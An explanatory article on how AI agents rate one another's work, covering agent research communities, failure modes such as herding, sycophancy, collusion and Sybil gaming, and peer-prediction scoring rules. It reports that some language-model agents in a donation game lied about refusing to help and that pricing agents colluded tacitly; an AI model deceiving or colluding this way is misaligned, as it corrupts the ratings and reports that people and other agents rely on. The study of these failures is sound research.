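# Peer ratings and reputation among AI agents: how they fail and which designs hold up

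## How AI agents rate one another

Peer rating among AI agents means having agents judge one another's work and using those judgements to decide which work to keep and which agents to trust. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, define an AI agent as a language model that has tools and runs in a loop. It reads something, acts on it by, for example, running a program or posting a message, then reads the result and continues. A population of agents is many of these loops running at once. The agents may be copies of one model or a mixture of a few, and they read one another's output through shared files, message boards or private mail. They rate work in ways people do, with upvotes, marks out of a hundred, referee reports, and decisions to accept or reject.

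Groups of AI agents need a way to filter their work because they can produce more than people can read. Gusev and Bernal Neira asked groups of ordinary coding agents to make progress in a scientific field, and supplied no ideas. Within the first day of one run, the agents had written more notes than the two researchers could read in a week. A few weeks later the drafts came to 1,699 pages, and the researchers estimated that a full review would take them months. So they had agents do the first round of review. A new agent with no memory of the work checked each result, and five new reviewers went over each stage of a paper until they found no major issue.

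Agent reviews are also cheap. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a twelve-week study in which 936 agents from 35 human-run laboratories wrote papers, reviewed each other and set up a journal. The journal handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65 in model fees, a little under four cents each. At that price a population can rate everything it makes, though how much the reviews are worth is a separate question.

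### Where agents already do this

Agents can rate proposed experiments before any computing power is allocated to them. Writing a proposal takes an agent very little computing power compared with running the experiment, so most proposals have to be turned down. *A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) presents Research City, a population of research agents that uses a grant panel for this. A human "mayor" publishes a call with a budget, and agents that lead research groups decide whether to apply. Three judges, each a language model with its own written persona, then score every proposal separately. One assesses whether the method supports the claim, another whether the work is worth the resources it needs, and the third whether the risk is worth taking. The highest-ranked proposals get computing power, within the call's budget. No human needs to act between the opening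 of the call and the first results.

Some ten thousand agents have done research there, under a few hundred group leaders. When Asaria and colleagues wrote, the leaders had filed about 150 proposals, close to a hundred of them for one small call, and a few tens had won grants. When all three judges marked the same proposals out of 100, the judges of method and value differed by less than a point on average, while the judge of boldness gave about twelve points less. The applicants may be timid or the judge may be severe, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which. *AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) describes a looser version of the same idea, in which a team of agents criticise their peers' proposals on a shared forum before anyone runs them.

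In other systems, agents rate work after it is done, and the rating determines what enters a shared archive. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) studies Station, a simulated research community that starts with six agents on three different models and runs for 300 rounds. When an agent submits a paper to the Archive Room, a reviewer agent assesses it under instructions modelled on those of a machine-learning workshop. Only accepted papers stay for others to read and cite. Agents can also post on any topic in a public forum, without review.

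The reviewer's verdict affects both the author and later agents. Ordinary agents leave after at most 150 rounds, but their accepted papers remain. An agent that proposes a new line of research must cite at least five archived papers, if there are that many. In Du and Chung's open-ended tasks, agents get no score for the task itself, so the reviewer's decision is one of the few outside signals of quality they receive. Station leaves that decision to one reviewer. ClawReview, a publishing platform whose maker introduced it in the LessWrong post *ai agents publishing and reviewing scientific papers*, accepts a paper only after enough positive reviews from agents.

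Social sites don't accept or reject submissions. On those that use upvotes, a post gains or loses standing as the votes come in. Moltbook is a Reddit-like site where agents post and, as *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (2026) notes, upvote one another's content while humans look on. Chenhao Tan's laboratory at the University of Chicago built Agent4Science, a social network for science whose participants are agents. The team describes it as a "moltbook" for AI scientists. According to the UChicago Data Science Institute, people configure the agents with different personalities and areas of expertise, and the agents share papers, write detailed reviews and debate.

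All of these communities have an operator who knows, at least roughly, who is taking part. An agent that hires another agent over the open internet has no such operator, but public registries of feedback exist for this purpose. ERC-8004, a standard for the Ethereum blockchain first drafted in 2025, specifies a registry where clients post scores for agents they have dealt with and later clients can look up those scores.

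### Three choices in every design

Three design choices have the most effect on how ratings behave in these systems. One is whether a score applies to a piece of work or to the agent that produced it. An *output rating* is a score, vote or accept-or-reject verdict that one agent gives to a piece of another agent's work. A *reputation score* is a number assigned to an agent based on past ratings of it. Station's reviewer produces output ratings, and an ERC-8004 registry stores data from which reputation scores can be calculated.

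Many systems have both, and their designers must decide how much one may affect the other. In Research City, a group leader's reputation comes from the success of its past projects, and a setting controls whether the panel sees that reputation. Asaria and colleagues expect early success to compound once reputation affects funding, so when the panel can see it, their design adds a lottery among the proposals near the funding line.

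Reputation also depends on a score staying attached to the same individual, which is mostly a safe assumption among people. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, points out that operators can copy an agent, replace it or run it under changing identities, which weakens both the reward for a good record and the penalty for a bad one. Törnberg proposes holding the human or organisation behind the agent accountable and keeping a record of which model did what.

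Designers also choose whether raters see earlier judgements. A *social signal* is any visible trace of those judgements, such as a vote count, a rank or an "accepted" label. Research City's judges score each proposal independently, and Törnberg recommends recording reviewers' assessments before they see one another's. Station similarly keeps newcomers from the common archive and from other agents for their first 20 rounds. With public vote counts, by contrast, every voter can see the running total.

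An agent that cannot see how others scored the work must read everything itself to find what is promising, and ratings were largely meant to save that effort. But Maier reports that in controlled trials within the study of 936 agents, agents that could see each other's scores crowded around an early leader instead of exploring.

Systems also differ in what a score affects. It may change only the order in which other agents read things, or it may determine who gets computing power, as in Research City, or which papers the community keeps. In Station, it can also confer authority. When the post of Supervisor is vacant, the next GPT-based agent to get a paper into the archive takes it. The Supervisor decides whether other agents may abandon a line of research early.

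Raters can also have something at stake. In MoltJournal, an experimental journal for research agents that Törnberg designed and runs, agents need credits to submit work and earn them by writing reviews. Torres (2026) notes in *No. 036* that reviews earn credits only if an editor judges them adequate. This gives agents a reason to review, but also to produce as many passable reviews as possible, and Törnberg lists credit farming and collusion among the likely side effects.

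### Four ways for ratings to fail

Suppose a team of agents has written ten programs for one task and can keep only one. The team doesn't have enough computing power to test all ten properly, so the agents read the code and vote. Program 7 is in fact the best.

In a *popularity cascade*, early choices shape later ones and the effect reinforces itself, so small accidents can decide the outcome. The first agent happens to open program 3, finds it decent and votes for it. The next agents see the vote, start with program 3 and add their own votes, and none of them reads as far as program 7. These later agents are *herding*, which means following earlier choices at the expense of their own judgement.

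*Sycophantic convergence* is agreement that agents reach by deferring to one another, not because the evidence improved. For example, two agents have read program 7 and rate it highest, but a third insists in the discussion that program 3 is cleaner, and the first two switch to program 3. The vote is now unanimous, though no agent has learned anything new about either program.

Ada Fang, who leads the development of ClawInstitute, a Harvard platform where agents review each other's research, said that AI models can be very homogeneous and tend to be very agreeable (John, 2026, *Kempner Researchers Create Social Network for "AI Scientists" to Collaborate*). An agreeable agent gives up a correct opinion under pressure, whereas homogeneous agents may never have had different opinions. Ten votes from ten copies of one model can therefore amount to a single opinion counted ten times, even if the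 copies never communicate. Hiding earlier votes may help with agreeableness but not with homogeneity.

In *collusion*, a group of raters deliberately coordinates to serve the group at the expense of accurate ratings. For example, the agents that wrote programs 1, 2 and 3 agree to give each other top marks and to mark down the rest. Program 7, written by an agent outside the group, comes fourth.

Research City's designers tried to prevent this by never letting applicants and judges exchange messages. Asaria and colleagues concede that this may not be enough, because in other researchers' experiments, pricing agents that communicated only through their prices still charged more than a competitive market would allow.

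*Gaming of reputation* means raising a reputation score through something other than good work. For example, program 3's author opens twenty extra accounts and has them praise its earlier programs. The team gives more weight to authors with a strong record, so it keeps program 3.

Those extra accounts are *Sybil identities*, many accounts that one party controls and uses to multiply its ratings. It takes less effort for an agent with a bad record to return under a new name. A record can also become inaccurate without any apparent scheme. In one Research City project, the system kept the agents' identities separate, but they all used the same computers. One agent looked through the jobs running there, mistook another laboratory's experiment for its own earlier work, and cited the results.

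Cascades and sycophantic convergence can happen in a team where every agent means well, but collusion and the gaming of reputation need an agent, or its operator, with something to gain. A remedy for the first kind of failure may therefore not work on the second. Secret ballots should weaken a cascade, but they don't undo a pact made beforehand and may make it harder to spot. If the vote on the ten programs decides nothing, no agent has a reason to rig it, but none has much reason to read the code carefully either, so raising the stakes can encourage both rigging and careful reading.

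### Three views of what ratings are good for

Researchers and designers disagree about how much a population of agents should rely on its own ratings. Some think ratings improve the population's work by directing computing power and attention to promising ideas and stopping weak ones before anyone spends resources on them. Others accept that raters may be careless or dishonest, but think their ratings can still be trusted if the system rewards honesty. One way to do this is *peer prediction*, a family of mechanisms that score a report by how well it predicts other agents' reports, without knowing the right answer. A third view is that no arrangement of raters can replace checking the work itself. ClawdLab, a platform for agent-run laboratories, follows this principle. According to *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026), a claim on ClawdLab has to pass a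 test by outside tools, and social consensus does not count.

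## The case for peer ratings

The case for letting agents rate one another starts with the *Condorcet jury theorem*, a result about voting that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose an odd number of voters, three or more, vote on a yes-or-no question that has a right answer. If each voter is right with the same probability, above one half, and they make their mistakes independently, then the majority is right more often than any one of them, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

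Suppose an operator asks eleven agents whether a program works and goes with the majority. Each agent is right 70% of the time, and the majority is right whenever at least six agents are. The chance that exactly k of the eleven are right is C(11, k) × 0.7^k × 0.3^(11−k), where C(11, k) is the number of ways to pick k raters out of eleven. For k from 6 to 11 this gives 13.2%, 22.0%, 25.7%, 20.0%, 9.3% and 2.0%, which add up to about 92%. Taking the majority therefore cuts the error rate from 30% to 8% without making any rater more accurate. With three raters the majority would be right 78% of the time, and with twenty-one it would be right 97% of the time. At the price Maier reports for the agents' journal, eleven reviews cost about 41 cents.

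Voting reduces accuracy when raters are wrong more often than right. If each rater is right only 40% of the time, a majority of eleven is right about 25% of the time. The benefit of voting also depends on independent errors, meaning that once the right answer is fixed, one rater's mistake must not make another's more likely. If eleven raters are each right 70% of the time but all err together, as copies of one model might, the majority is also right only 70% of the time.

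### Reputation as a reason to behave well

A vote decides what to do with one piece of work, but a reputation score can also change how agents behave, because agents that will be judged on their past behavior have a reason to behave well. Two agents that deal with each other repeatedly hardly need such scores, since each can repay the other directly. In a large population, most encounters are between strangers, but cooperation can still rely on *indirect reciprocity*, which means helping those known to have helped others. This requires a way for strangers to find out who has helped.

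In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) built such a system, called RepuNet, for groups of language-model agents (the "MASs", or multi-agent systems, of the title). Twenty agents start with no links to one another. Some have instructions to care about the group's welfare and others to look after themselves.

After two agents interact, each writes an assessment of the other, with some text and a number from −1 to 1. Each also writes a self-assessment of how it thinks others see it. When the agents meet again, they revise these assessments based on the new encounter. An agent can also gossip about its partner to a third agent, which then updates its own assessment of that partner. Finally, the agent decides whether to form or keep a link to its partner, and these links affect whom it meets later. An agent that hears bad gossip about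 another can cut their link, but gossip alone cannot create a link to an agent the listener has never met. The language model makes all these decisions in response to prompts, and no formula calculates the number.

Ren and colleagues tried RepuNet in three situations where selfish choices hurt the group:

- In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two agents each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing.
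- In the energy programme, agents decide whether to join a scheme that lowers everyone's energy demand but inconveniences those who take part. They can change their minds after every five rounds of conversation.
- In the investment game, one agent proposes how to split the proceeds of an investment. If the investor accepts, its money doubles, and the first agent then either honours the split or breaks it.

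Ren and colleagues tested the full system and versions with parts removed. The cooperation rates below are averages over the last five rounds of five runs.

| Version | Prisoner's Dilemma | Energy programme | Investment game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputations, no gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip, no reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

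These are large effects, and the networks changed along with the behaviour. Cooperative agents linked up into dense clusters and left the defectors isolated.

Most of the benefit, though, came from agents keeping records of partners they had met themselves. Removing gossip lowered results by only two to four percentage points. An agent can learn a good deal first-hand in a group of twenty, but this is much harder among the roughly ten thousand agents of Research City. The gossip also gave little warning of bad partners, since about 90% of it in the energy programme was positive. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the value of remembering partners than for indirect reciprocity, where agents rely on what others report.

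The cause of the cooperation is also somewhat uncertain, because the versions without reputations drop the agents' assessments of themselves as well as of others. Agents in the full system may have cooperated because partners could abandon them, or partly because the prompts kept reminding them of their image.

### Gossip among selfish agents

Some of RepuNet's agents set out to be helpful. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked whether reputation can sustain cooperation when every agent is self-interested. They instruct each agent in their system, ALIGN, to maximise its own long-term payoff. In their main test, nine agents play a donation game over 36 rounds, and no two meet twice, so a recipient can't repay its donor directly. In each round, a donor can pay 1 unit so that the recipient gains 5, or keep its unit.

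Only the recipient sees what the donor did. The recipient then writes a public message about the donor in a praising, neutral, mocking, complaining or critical tone. The message goes into a permanent log that every agent can read. When the donor later needs help from another agent, that agent consults the log and its own memory, decides whether to give, and writes a short reflection on its strategy for use in later rounds.

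Zhu and colleagues also worked out when a selfish agent should help. Let c be the cost of helping, b the benefit of being helped, and γ (the discount factor) the value today of one unit of payoff next round. Suppose recipients report truthfully and donors help everyone except those with a reported refusal. An agent in good standing alternates between giving and receiving, so its total payoff, starting from a turn as donor, is

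−c + γb − γ²c + γ³b − … = (γb − c) / (1 − γ²).

An agent that refuses saves c now, but nobody helps it again, so its total is 0. Helping therefore does at least as well as refusing when γ is at least c/b, which here is 1/5. This result requires a game with no known end. If everyone knows which round is the last, a donor has no reason to help in that round, so it has none in the round before, and so on back to the first. Even in an endless game, cooperation is only one possible outcome, because an agent gains nothing by helping if all other donors refuse whatever the log contains.

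The researchers ran the game on eight language models. Without gossip, six of them never cooperated, while GPT-4o mini cooperated 36% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 8%. With gossip, cooperation rates ranged from 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 100% for DeepSeek-V3.1 in its reasoning mode. This is the cleaner demonstration of indirect reciprocity because agents in this game could not rely on earlier dealings with the same partner, so the increase must come from the public messages.

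The reasoning models mostly stopped cooperating where the theory predicts they should. When Zhu and colleagues lowered γ to 0.1, below the threshold, DeepSeek's cooperation rate fell from 100% to zero and that of OpenAI's o4-mini fell from 98% to 1%. When the agents knew the game would end after 36 rounds, the four reasoning models cooperated at most 2% of the time, even with gossip, but GPT-4o mini still cooperated 96% of the time. RepuNet's main experiments also used GPT-4o mini, so some of RepuNet's success may come from that model's tendency to cooperate. That tendency can't explain all of it, because GPT-4o mini cooperated only 9% of the time in RepuNet's Prisoner's Dilemma without reputations and gossip.

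The test closest to rating work is a simulated market with six sellers and six buyers. Sellers choose between high quality and a cheaper low quality, and buyers post reviews. With DeepSeek in reasoning mode, reviews raised the share of high-quality products from 11% to 99% and the share of purchases that were customised, which are more expensive, from 8% to 95%. Reviews had little effect with GPT-4o mini. The share of high-quality products rose from zero to 13%, and buyers still avoided customised products. In a separate investment game, reviews had no effect on two of the eight models, which invested almost nothing with or without them. A reputation system may therefore work well for one model and hardly at all for another, so an operator would have to test it on the models in use.

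The form of the rating also mattered. Zhu and colleagues replaced the written messages with a 1 or 0. When the agents had no agreed meaning for the two signals, cooperation fell sharply for most models, because donors saw no reliable link between good behavior and a good rating. An agreed meaning helped, although several models still did worse than with written messages. This suggests that a site that shows only upvotes discards useful information.

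In all these games, the raters could easily judge what they were rating. A recipient knows whether it received the donation, and a buyer learns what it bought. But an agent reviewing a proof or a research plan often can't be sure whether the work is good, so even an honest rater can give a wrong rating.

### Screening ideas before running them

Ratings can also save money. Having an agent read a proposed experiment costs far less than running it, so even a mediocre filter may save more than it costs. AutoScientists, whose agents criticise one another's proposals on a forum, tests this on real research tasks.

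Its standard setup has nine agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6. Three analysts study past results and propose experiments, and the other six run them. The agents first discuss which directions look promising, criticise one another's suggestions and form teams. Each team then works through a queue of proposals. All the agents can see the best program so far, the full log of results and a list of dead ends. If a team stops making progress, the agents reopen the discussion and may regroup.

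Gao and colleagues compared AutoScientists with Autoresearch, a single agent that makes changes and tests them one after another. On 24 biomedical machine-learning tasks, AutoScientists averaged the 74th percentile on public leaderboards, and Autoresearch averaged the 66th. AutoScientists also extended an existing method for predicting the effects of protein mutations, raising the average rank correlation between its predictions and laboratory measurements from 0.657 to 0.700 across 217 datasets.

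A third task was to improve the training program of a small language model, with five minutes of computing per experiment. AutoScientists reached the same level of performance after 34 experiments as Autoresearch did after 65. Both systems then started from a program that AutoScientists had already improved. AutoScientists found seven further improvements in 93 experiments, while Autoresearch found none in 100.

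The advantage is mainly speed. In longer runs from the original program, Autoresearch eventually matched AutoScientists to within measurement noise. Gao and colleagues gave both systems the same budget for experiments but did not equalize how much their language models read and wrote, and AutoScientists' models did more of both. The extra language model use is worthwhile only where experiments are expensive, as in much of science.

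How much of the gain comes from the critique is harder to establish. Gao and colleagues ran a version without feedback between agents, and it did worse on all four tasks they tried:

| Task and measure | Full system | No feedback between agents |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting whether a drug blocks a heart channel (AUROC, higher is better) | 0.867 | 0.819 |
| Predicting signalling between cells (odds-ratio score, higher is better) | 0.924 | 0.908 |
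| Predicting how drugs bind to blood proteins (correlation, higher is better) | 0.873 | 0.714 |
| Training a small language model (bits per byte, lower is better) | 0.9777 | 0.9814 |

The largest drop, on blood proteins, was measured on 34 test molecules, and each figure for the version without feedback comes from a single run. The language-model result is more reliable because the gap is more than twice the typical chance variation between runs.

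But the agents in the version without feedback lost much more than critique. They could no longer comment on results, report near misses, rank directions or reopen the discussion when progress stalled. In the language-model task they still found improvements throughout the run, but more slowly, and Gao and colleagues attribute the delay to teams repeating one another's work. If so, much of the benefit came from agents telling each other what they had tried, which doesn't require ratings.

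None of the comparisons removes only the critique. A direct test would be to run a random sample of the proposals the agents rejected and see whether they do worse than the accepted ones. Whatever the filter contributes, it is coarse, since only about one experiment in ten led to an accepted improvement in three full runs of the language-model task.

### When a false rating pays

AutoScientists' agents all want the same program to improve, so none of them gains by talking down a good idea. ALIGN's recipients also have little reason to lie, and Zhu and colleagues' proof that truthful gossip is stable depends on this. In the proof, agents treat a recipient according to what others have reported about it, and its own messages about donors don't affect its payoff. It therefore has no incentive either to lie or to tell the truth.

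An agent that judges a rival's proposal while its own competes for the same computing power has an incentive to mark the rival down, because a lower score for the rival improves its own chances. None of the three studies tests whether agents mark down rivals when they are rewarded for it.

Zhu and colleagues came closest by letting donors post reports about themselves next to the recipient's message, so a donor could refuse to give and then claim to have given. DeepSeek in reasoning mode and o4-mini kept cooperating at least 94% of the time and almost always reported truthfully. But cooperation dropped from 69% to zero for Qwen3, from 73% to 22% for Kimi K2 and from 94% to 15% for Llama 4 Maverick, and their donors often lied about refusing to give. In the first round of one game, a Qwen3 donor reasoned that nobody had a track record yet, so other agents would not know which of two conflicting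 reports to believe. Lying left these models worse off in the long run because cooperation collapsed.

The researchers also added two agents scripted to collude by always refusing to give, praising each other and accusing everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still ended up better off than the pair because they checked the public messages against their own experience. The pair were easy to catch, though, since any agent they had refused knew the praise was false. A rater that gave generously and lied only about its rivals would leave much less evidence.

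## The case for scoring raters by peer prediction

In the experiments on gossip and reviews, no agent earned anything for rating accurately. An operator could pay for accuracy, but it would have to check the work itself to find out which ratings are accurate. Peer prediction avoids this by comparing raters with one another. If two agents have both read a program carefully, one's opinion is evidence about the other's, and a payment can depend on how closely their opinions are related. Supporters of peer prediction think that, with the right formula, a rater earns most by reading carefully and reporting what it found.

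*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) introduced the method for human reviewers, who could be rewarded with money or with points and privileges on a website. AI agents could be rewarded with review credits like MoltJournal's, or with computing time. The theory assumes that raters try to maximize their average reward, and only tests on language models can show how closely the models fit that assumption.

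### Scoring a forecast

The method borrows a tool for judging forecasters, the *scoring rule*, which computes a score from the probabilities a forecaster announced and the outcome that followed. A scoring rule is *proper* if forecasters get their highest expected score by announcing the probabilities they believe, and *strictly proper* if every other announcement gives a lower expected score.

Some natural scoring rules are not proper. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 68% chance, and the rule's score is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. An honest forecast scores 0.68 × 0.68 + 0.32 × 0.32 = 0.56 on average. Announcing that the event is certain scores 0.68 on average, so this rule rewards exaggeration.

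The *logarithmic rule* pays the natural logarithm of that probability instead:

score = ln q(outcome),

where q(outcome) is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Scores are zero or negative, and a forecaster who announces certainty and turns out to be wrong loses an infinite amount. If the forecaster's real beliefs are p, announcing q instead lowers the expected score by the sum of p × ln(p/q) over all outcomes. That sum is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so the rule is strictly proper.

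Infinite losses are awkward when some outcomes are very unlikely. Peer prediction works with any strictly proper scoring rule, and Miller and colleagues also discuss bounded ones. The quadratic rule, for example, gives a score of twice the probability announced for the outcome that occurred, minus the sum of the squares of all the announced probabilities.

### Turning a rating into a forecast

The raters themselves never announce probabilities. They only give ratings, and the operator turns each rating into a forecast of somebody else's rating.

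Suppose a program is good or bad with equal chance, and an agent that reads it forms the right impression 80% of the time. Once the program's quality is fixed, the agents' mistakes are independent. The mechanism then has five steps:

1. The operator writes down what it knows in advance, here the 50% and the 80%.
2. Each agent reads the program and reports "good" or "bad" without seeing the other reports.
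3. The operator assigns each agent a *reference rater*, another agent that has rated the same program.
4. Treating the agent's report as honest evidence, the operator uses Bayes' rule to calculate how likely the reference rater is to report "good" or "bad".
5. It scores that forecast against the reference rater's actual report, and the score is the agent's payment.

Consider an agent that finds the program good. The program is then good with probability 0.8, so the chance that the reference rater also finds it good is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If the agent reports "good", the operator forecasts a 68% chance of "good" and a 32% chance of "bad". If the agent reports "bad", the operator swaps the two figures. As long as the reference rater is honest, the agent can expect:

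- for an honest report, 0.68 × ln 0.68 + 0.32 × ln 0.32 = −0.63
- for a false report, 0.68 × ln 0.32 + 0.32 × ln 0.68 = −0.90

The calculation is the same for an agent that finds the program bad. Honesty is therefore a *Nash equilibrium*, a situation in which nobody gains by changing only their own behaviour. Miller and colleagues proved this for any finite number of quality levels and grades, provided that different impressions lead to different forecasts. If raters were right only half the time, every report would produce the same forecast, and an agent could report anything without changing its score.

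The operator can add a constant to all the scores or multiply them by a positive number without changing which report is best. Adding 1.14 here ensures that no agent loses points. Multiplying can make reading the program worthwhile. An agent that skips the reading expects a score of −0.76 whatever it reports, and reading raises its expected score by about 0.14 points. If careful reading costs four cents, about what a review cost in Maier's study, each point has to be worth more than about 30 cents.

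Larger payments can also outweigh an agent's interest in the result. A false report loses an agent 0.27 points on average. An agent that would gain ten cents by marking down a rival therefore still does best to be honest if a point is worth more than about 37 cents, ignoring the effort of reading. But the operator has to guess how much the agent stands to gain, and honest ratings could become very expensive if the rating decides who gets a large grant of computing power.

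Raters can report one at a time instead of all at once. The operator can score each rater against the next one to report and update its forecasts as ratings arrive. But the last rater then has no reference rater and no reason to be honest, so the rater before it has no reason to be honest either, and so on back to the first. Miller and colleagues suggest holding back the last few reports and scoring those raters in a ring. With ten raters, the eighth would be scored against the ninth, the ninth against the tenth, and the tenth against the eighth.

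### When everyone says "good"

*Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) names two main limitations of this mechanism. The operator must know the probabilities used in the forecasts, and the mechanism has dishonest equilibria that often pay more than honesty.

In the example, suppose every agent reports "good" without reading anything. Each report leads to a forecast of 68% for "good", and the reference rater always says "good", so each agent scores ln 0.68 = −0.39. That is better than the −0.63 for honest reporting, and it saves the effort of reading. An agent that reported "bad" while the others reported "good" would score ln 0.32 = −1.14. This is an *uninformative equilibrium*, in which the reports have nothing to do with the work and no rater gains by changing strategy alone.

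A better scoring rule is not enough to fix this. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) cites a 2005 result by Radu Jurca and Boi Faltings for two raters, one item and two possible ratings. If raters report only their ratings and honesty is an equilibrium, there is always an uninformative equilibrium with a higher payoff than the honest one.

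A simpler scheme awards one point whenever two raters agree. It has the same flaw, since honest agents average 0.68 points and agents that always say "good" get 1. The two schemes create the same incentives in this example because the logarithmic rule gives −0.39 for a match and −1.14 for a mismatch, which rewards agreement on a different scale.

Paying for agreement and peer prediction create different incentives when good and bad work are not equally common. Suppose 90% of programs are good. An agent that finds a program bad should still expect the reference rater to say "good", with a probability of about 62%. If the operator pays for agreement, the agent can expect to earn 0.62 by lying and 0.38 by being honest, so honesty is not an equilibrium. Under peer prediction, the agent expects −0.67 for honesty and −0.74 for lying, because the operator already knows that "good" is the common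 answer and gives little credit for predicting it. Miller and colleagues illustrate the problem with an eBay buyer who has a bad experience with a seller of excellent reputation. If the buyer were paid for agreeing with the next buyer, they would keep quiet about the bad experience.

The operator can make it less profitable for all raters to say "good". With at least three raters, it can subtract from each agent's payment another rater's score that the agent can't influence. The payments then add up to zero, so the raters can't all gain by colluding. But honest raters also earn zero on average, so they can all say "good" without reading the work and expect to earn just as much.

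It is unclear how often raters would settle on such an equilibrium. Shnayder and colleagues report mixed results from experiments with people. One experiment found compelling evidence that uninformative equilibria matter. Another found no problem, but its participants had many possible answers, which would have made it harder to settle on one. With only two answers, raters need very little coordination to always say "good".

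One repair keeps the original design but changes the payments. For two possible ratings, *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong et al., 2016) works out every equilibrium and adjusts the payments so that the honest one pays raters the most. This requires reports from many raters, and the operator still has to know the probabilities in advance.

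### Comparing ratings across tasks

*Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) shows how to do without that knowledge by using ratings of several programs. Agents that always say "good" agree even when they are rating different programs, so an operator can distinguish them from agents that agree because they both read the same program. The operator can't make this distinction from ratings of a single program.

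Suppose two agents both rate program A. The first also rates program B, and the second also rates program C. They each gain one point if they agree on A and lose one point if the first agent's rating of B matches the second agent's rating of C. Honest agents agree on A with probability 0.68. They match on B and C with probability 0.5, since these are different programs and half of all ratings are "good". Their expected score is therefore 0.68 − 0.5 = 0.18. If both always say "good", they match in both comparisons and score 1 − 1 = 0.

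The table shows what an agent earns on average for each program under the three rules, when good and bad programs are equally common.

| What the agents do | Logarithmic rule | Payment for agreement | Dasgupta and Ghosh |
|---|---|---|---|
| All are honest | −0.63 | 0.68 | 0.18 |
| One reports the opposite of what it finds, the rest are honest (payment to that one) | −0.90 | 0.32 | −0.18 |
| All say "good" | −0.39 | 1.00 | 0 |
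| All toss a coin | −0.76 | 0.50 | 0 |
| All report the opposite of what they find | −0.63 | 0.68 | 0.18 |

Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that reading carefully and reporting honestly is an equilibrium under their rule, and that no other equilibrium gives raters a higher payoff. Raters may differ in ability, and the operator needs to know only that each is right more than half the time and that the answers aren't nearly all the same. The proof covers tasks with two possible ratings. It also requires that tasks look alike before raters read them, so that raters can't tell which ones are worth skipping, and that raters don't know who their reference raters are.

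The last row of the table, where all agents reverse their ratings, is the only one that ties with honesty, because swapping the labels loses no information. Raters gain nothing by doing this instead of rating honestly, and Dasgupta and Ghosh consider it unnatural and risky for them.

Rating everything "good" is still an equilibrium, although it pays nothing, because an agent earns zero however carefully it reads if the other raters ignore the work. Dasgupta and Ghosh propose adding some trusted raters who are always honest and are right more than half the time. An agent can then earn something by reading, as long as there is any chance that its reference rater is a trusted one. If the payments are high enough to cover the effort, everyone ignoring the work is no longer an equilibrium. The operator doesn't need to know which raters are the trusted ones.

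This could be expensive if trusted raters are rare. When everyone is honest and reading costs four cents, a point must be worth a little over 22 cents to make reading worthwhile. But if only 5% of reference raters are trusted, with the same 80% accuracy, and the rest say "good" to everything, reading earns an agent 0.18 × 0.05 = 0.009 points, so a point must be worth more than $4.44. Once everyone was reading in response to these payments, the operator would be spending about 80 cents on each review that cost an agent four cents. The operator could presumably lower the payments once agents were rating honestly, but they might then go back to saying "good".

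The incentive also shrinks when most programs are of the same quality. If 90% of programs are good, honest agents earn only 0.065 points on average, because ratings of different programs match 62% of the time. An operator looking for a few bad programs among many good ones would therefore need to pay raters about three times as much per point to cover the same reading cost.

### More than two grades

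Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule can fail when raters give marks out of five. If one agent gives an essay a 1, another is more likely to give it a 1 or a 2, but the rule only rewards identical marks. Two agents can therefore score higher by agreeing to report 1 whenever they think an essay deserves a 1 or a 2. Shnayder and colleagues looked at 325,523 marks students gave one another in 17 online courses. The condition that rules out such merging held for about a third of the questions with three possible marks, and for none with four or five.

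Their solution, *Correlated Agreement*, changes what counts as a match. For each pair of marks i and j, let

Δ(i, j) = P(i and j on the same task) − P(i) × P(j).

Δ is positive if two raters give the marks i and j to the same work more often than they would by chance. Correlated Agreement counts the pair as a match when Δ is positive. Like the earlier rule, it adds one point for a match on a shared task and deducts one for a match across different tasks. A 1 and a 2 now count as a match, so agents gain nothing by merging them.

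The proof is that honest raters earn the sum of all the positive values of Δ, which is the most any combination of strategies can earn. A rater that always gives the same rating earns zero, because each row and column of Δ adds up to zero. In the example with two ratings, Δ is 0.09 for each matching pair and −0.09 for each mismatched pair, so honest raters earn 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18, as before.

Shnayder and colleagues call the resulting guarantee *informed truthfulness*. No strategy scores higher than honest reporting, and rating without reading always scores lower. However, some ways of misreporting after a careful reading may score just as well as honesty. If "ape" and "monkey" have the same pattern of matches with every other label, an agent that sees an ape can report a monkey and get the same score. Roughly half of the course questions had marks that were interchangeable in this way.

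*The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) explains that to use Correlated Agreement, the operator has to know which pairs of grades are positively correlated, though not how strongly. If the operator doesn't know, it can learn the pattern from the reports. It splits the tasks into two halves and uses the pattern from each half to score the other, so an agent's reports on a task never affect the rule for scoring that task. Honesty is then the best strategy only to within a small margin and with high probability. In the bound that Shnayder and colleagues proved, the number of tasks needed grows with the cube of the number of grades, so going from two grades to four multiplies it by eight. *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2026) adapts Correlated Agreement for federated learning, in which separate parties train a shared model.

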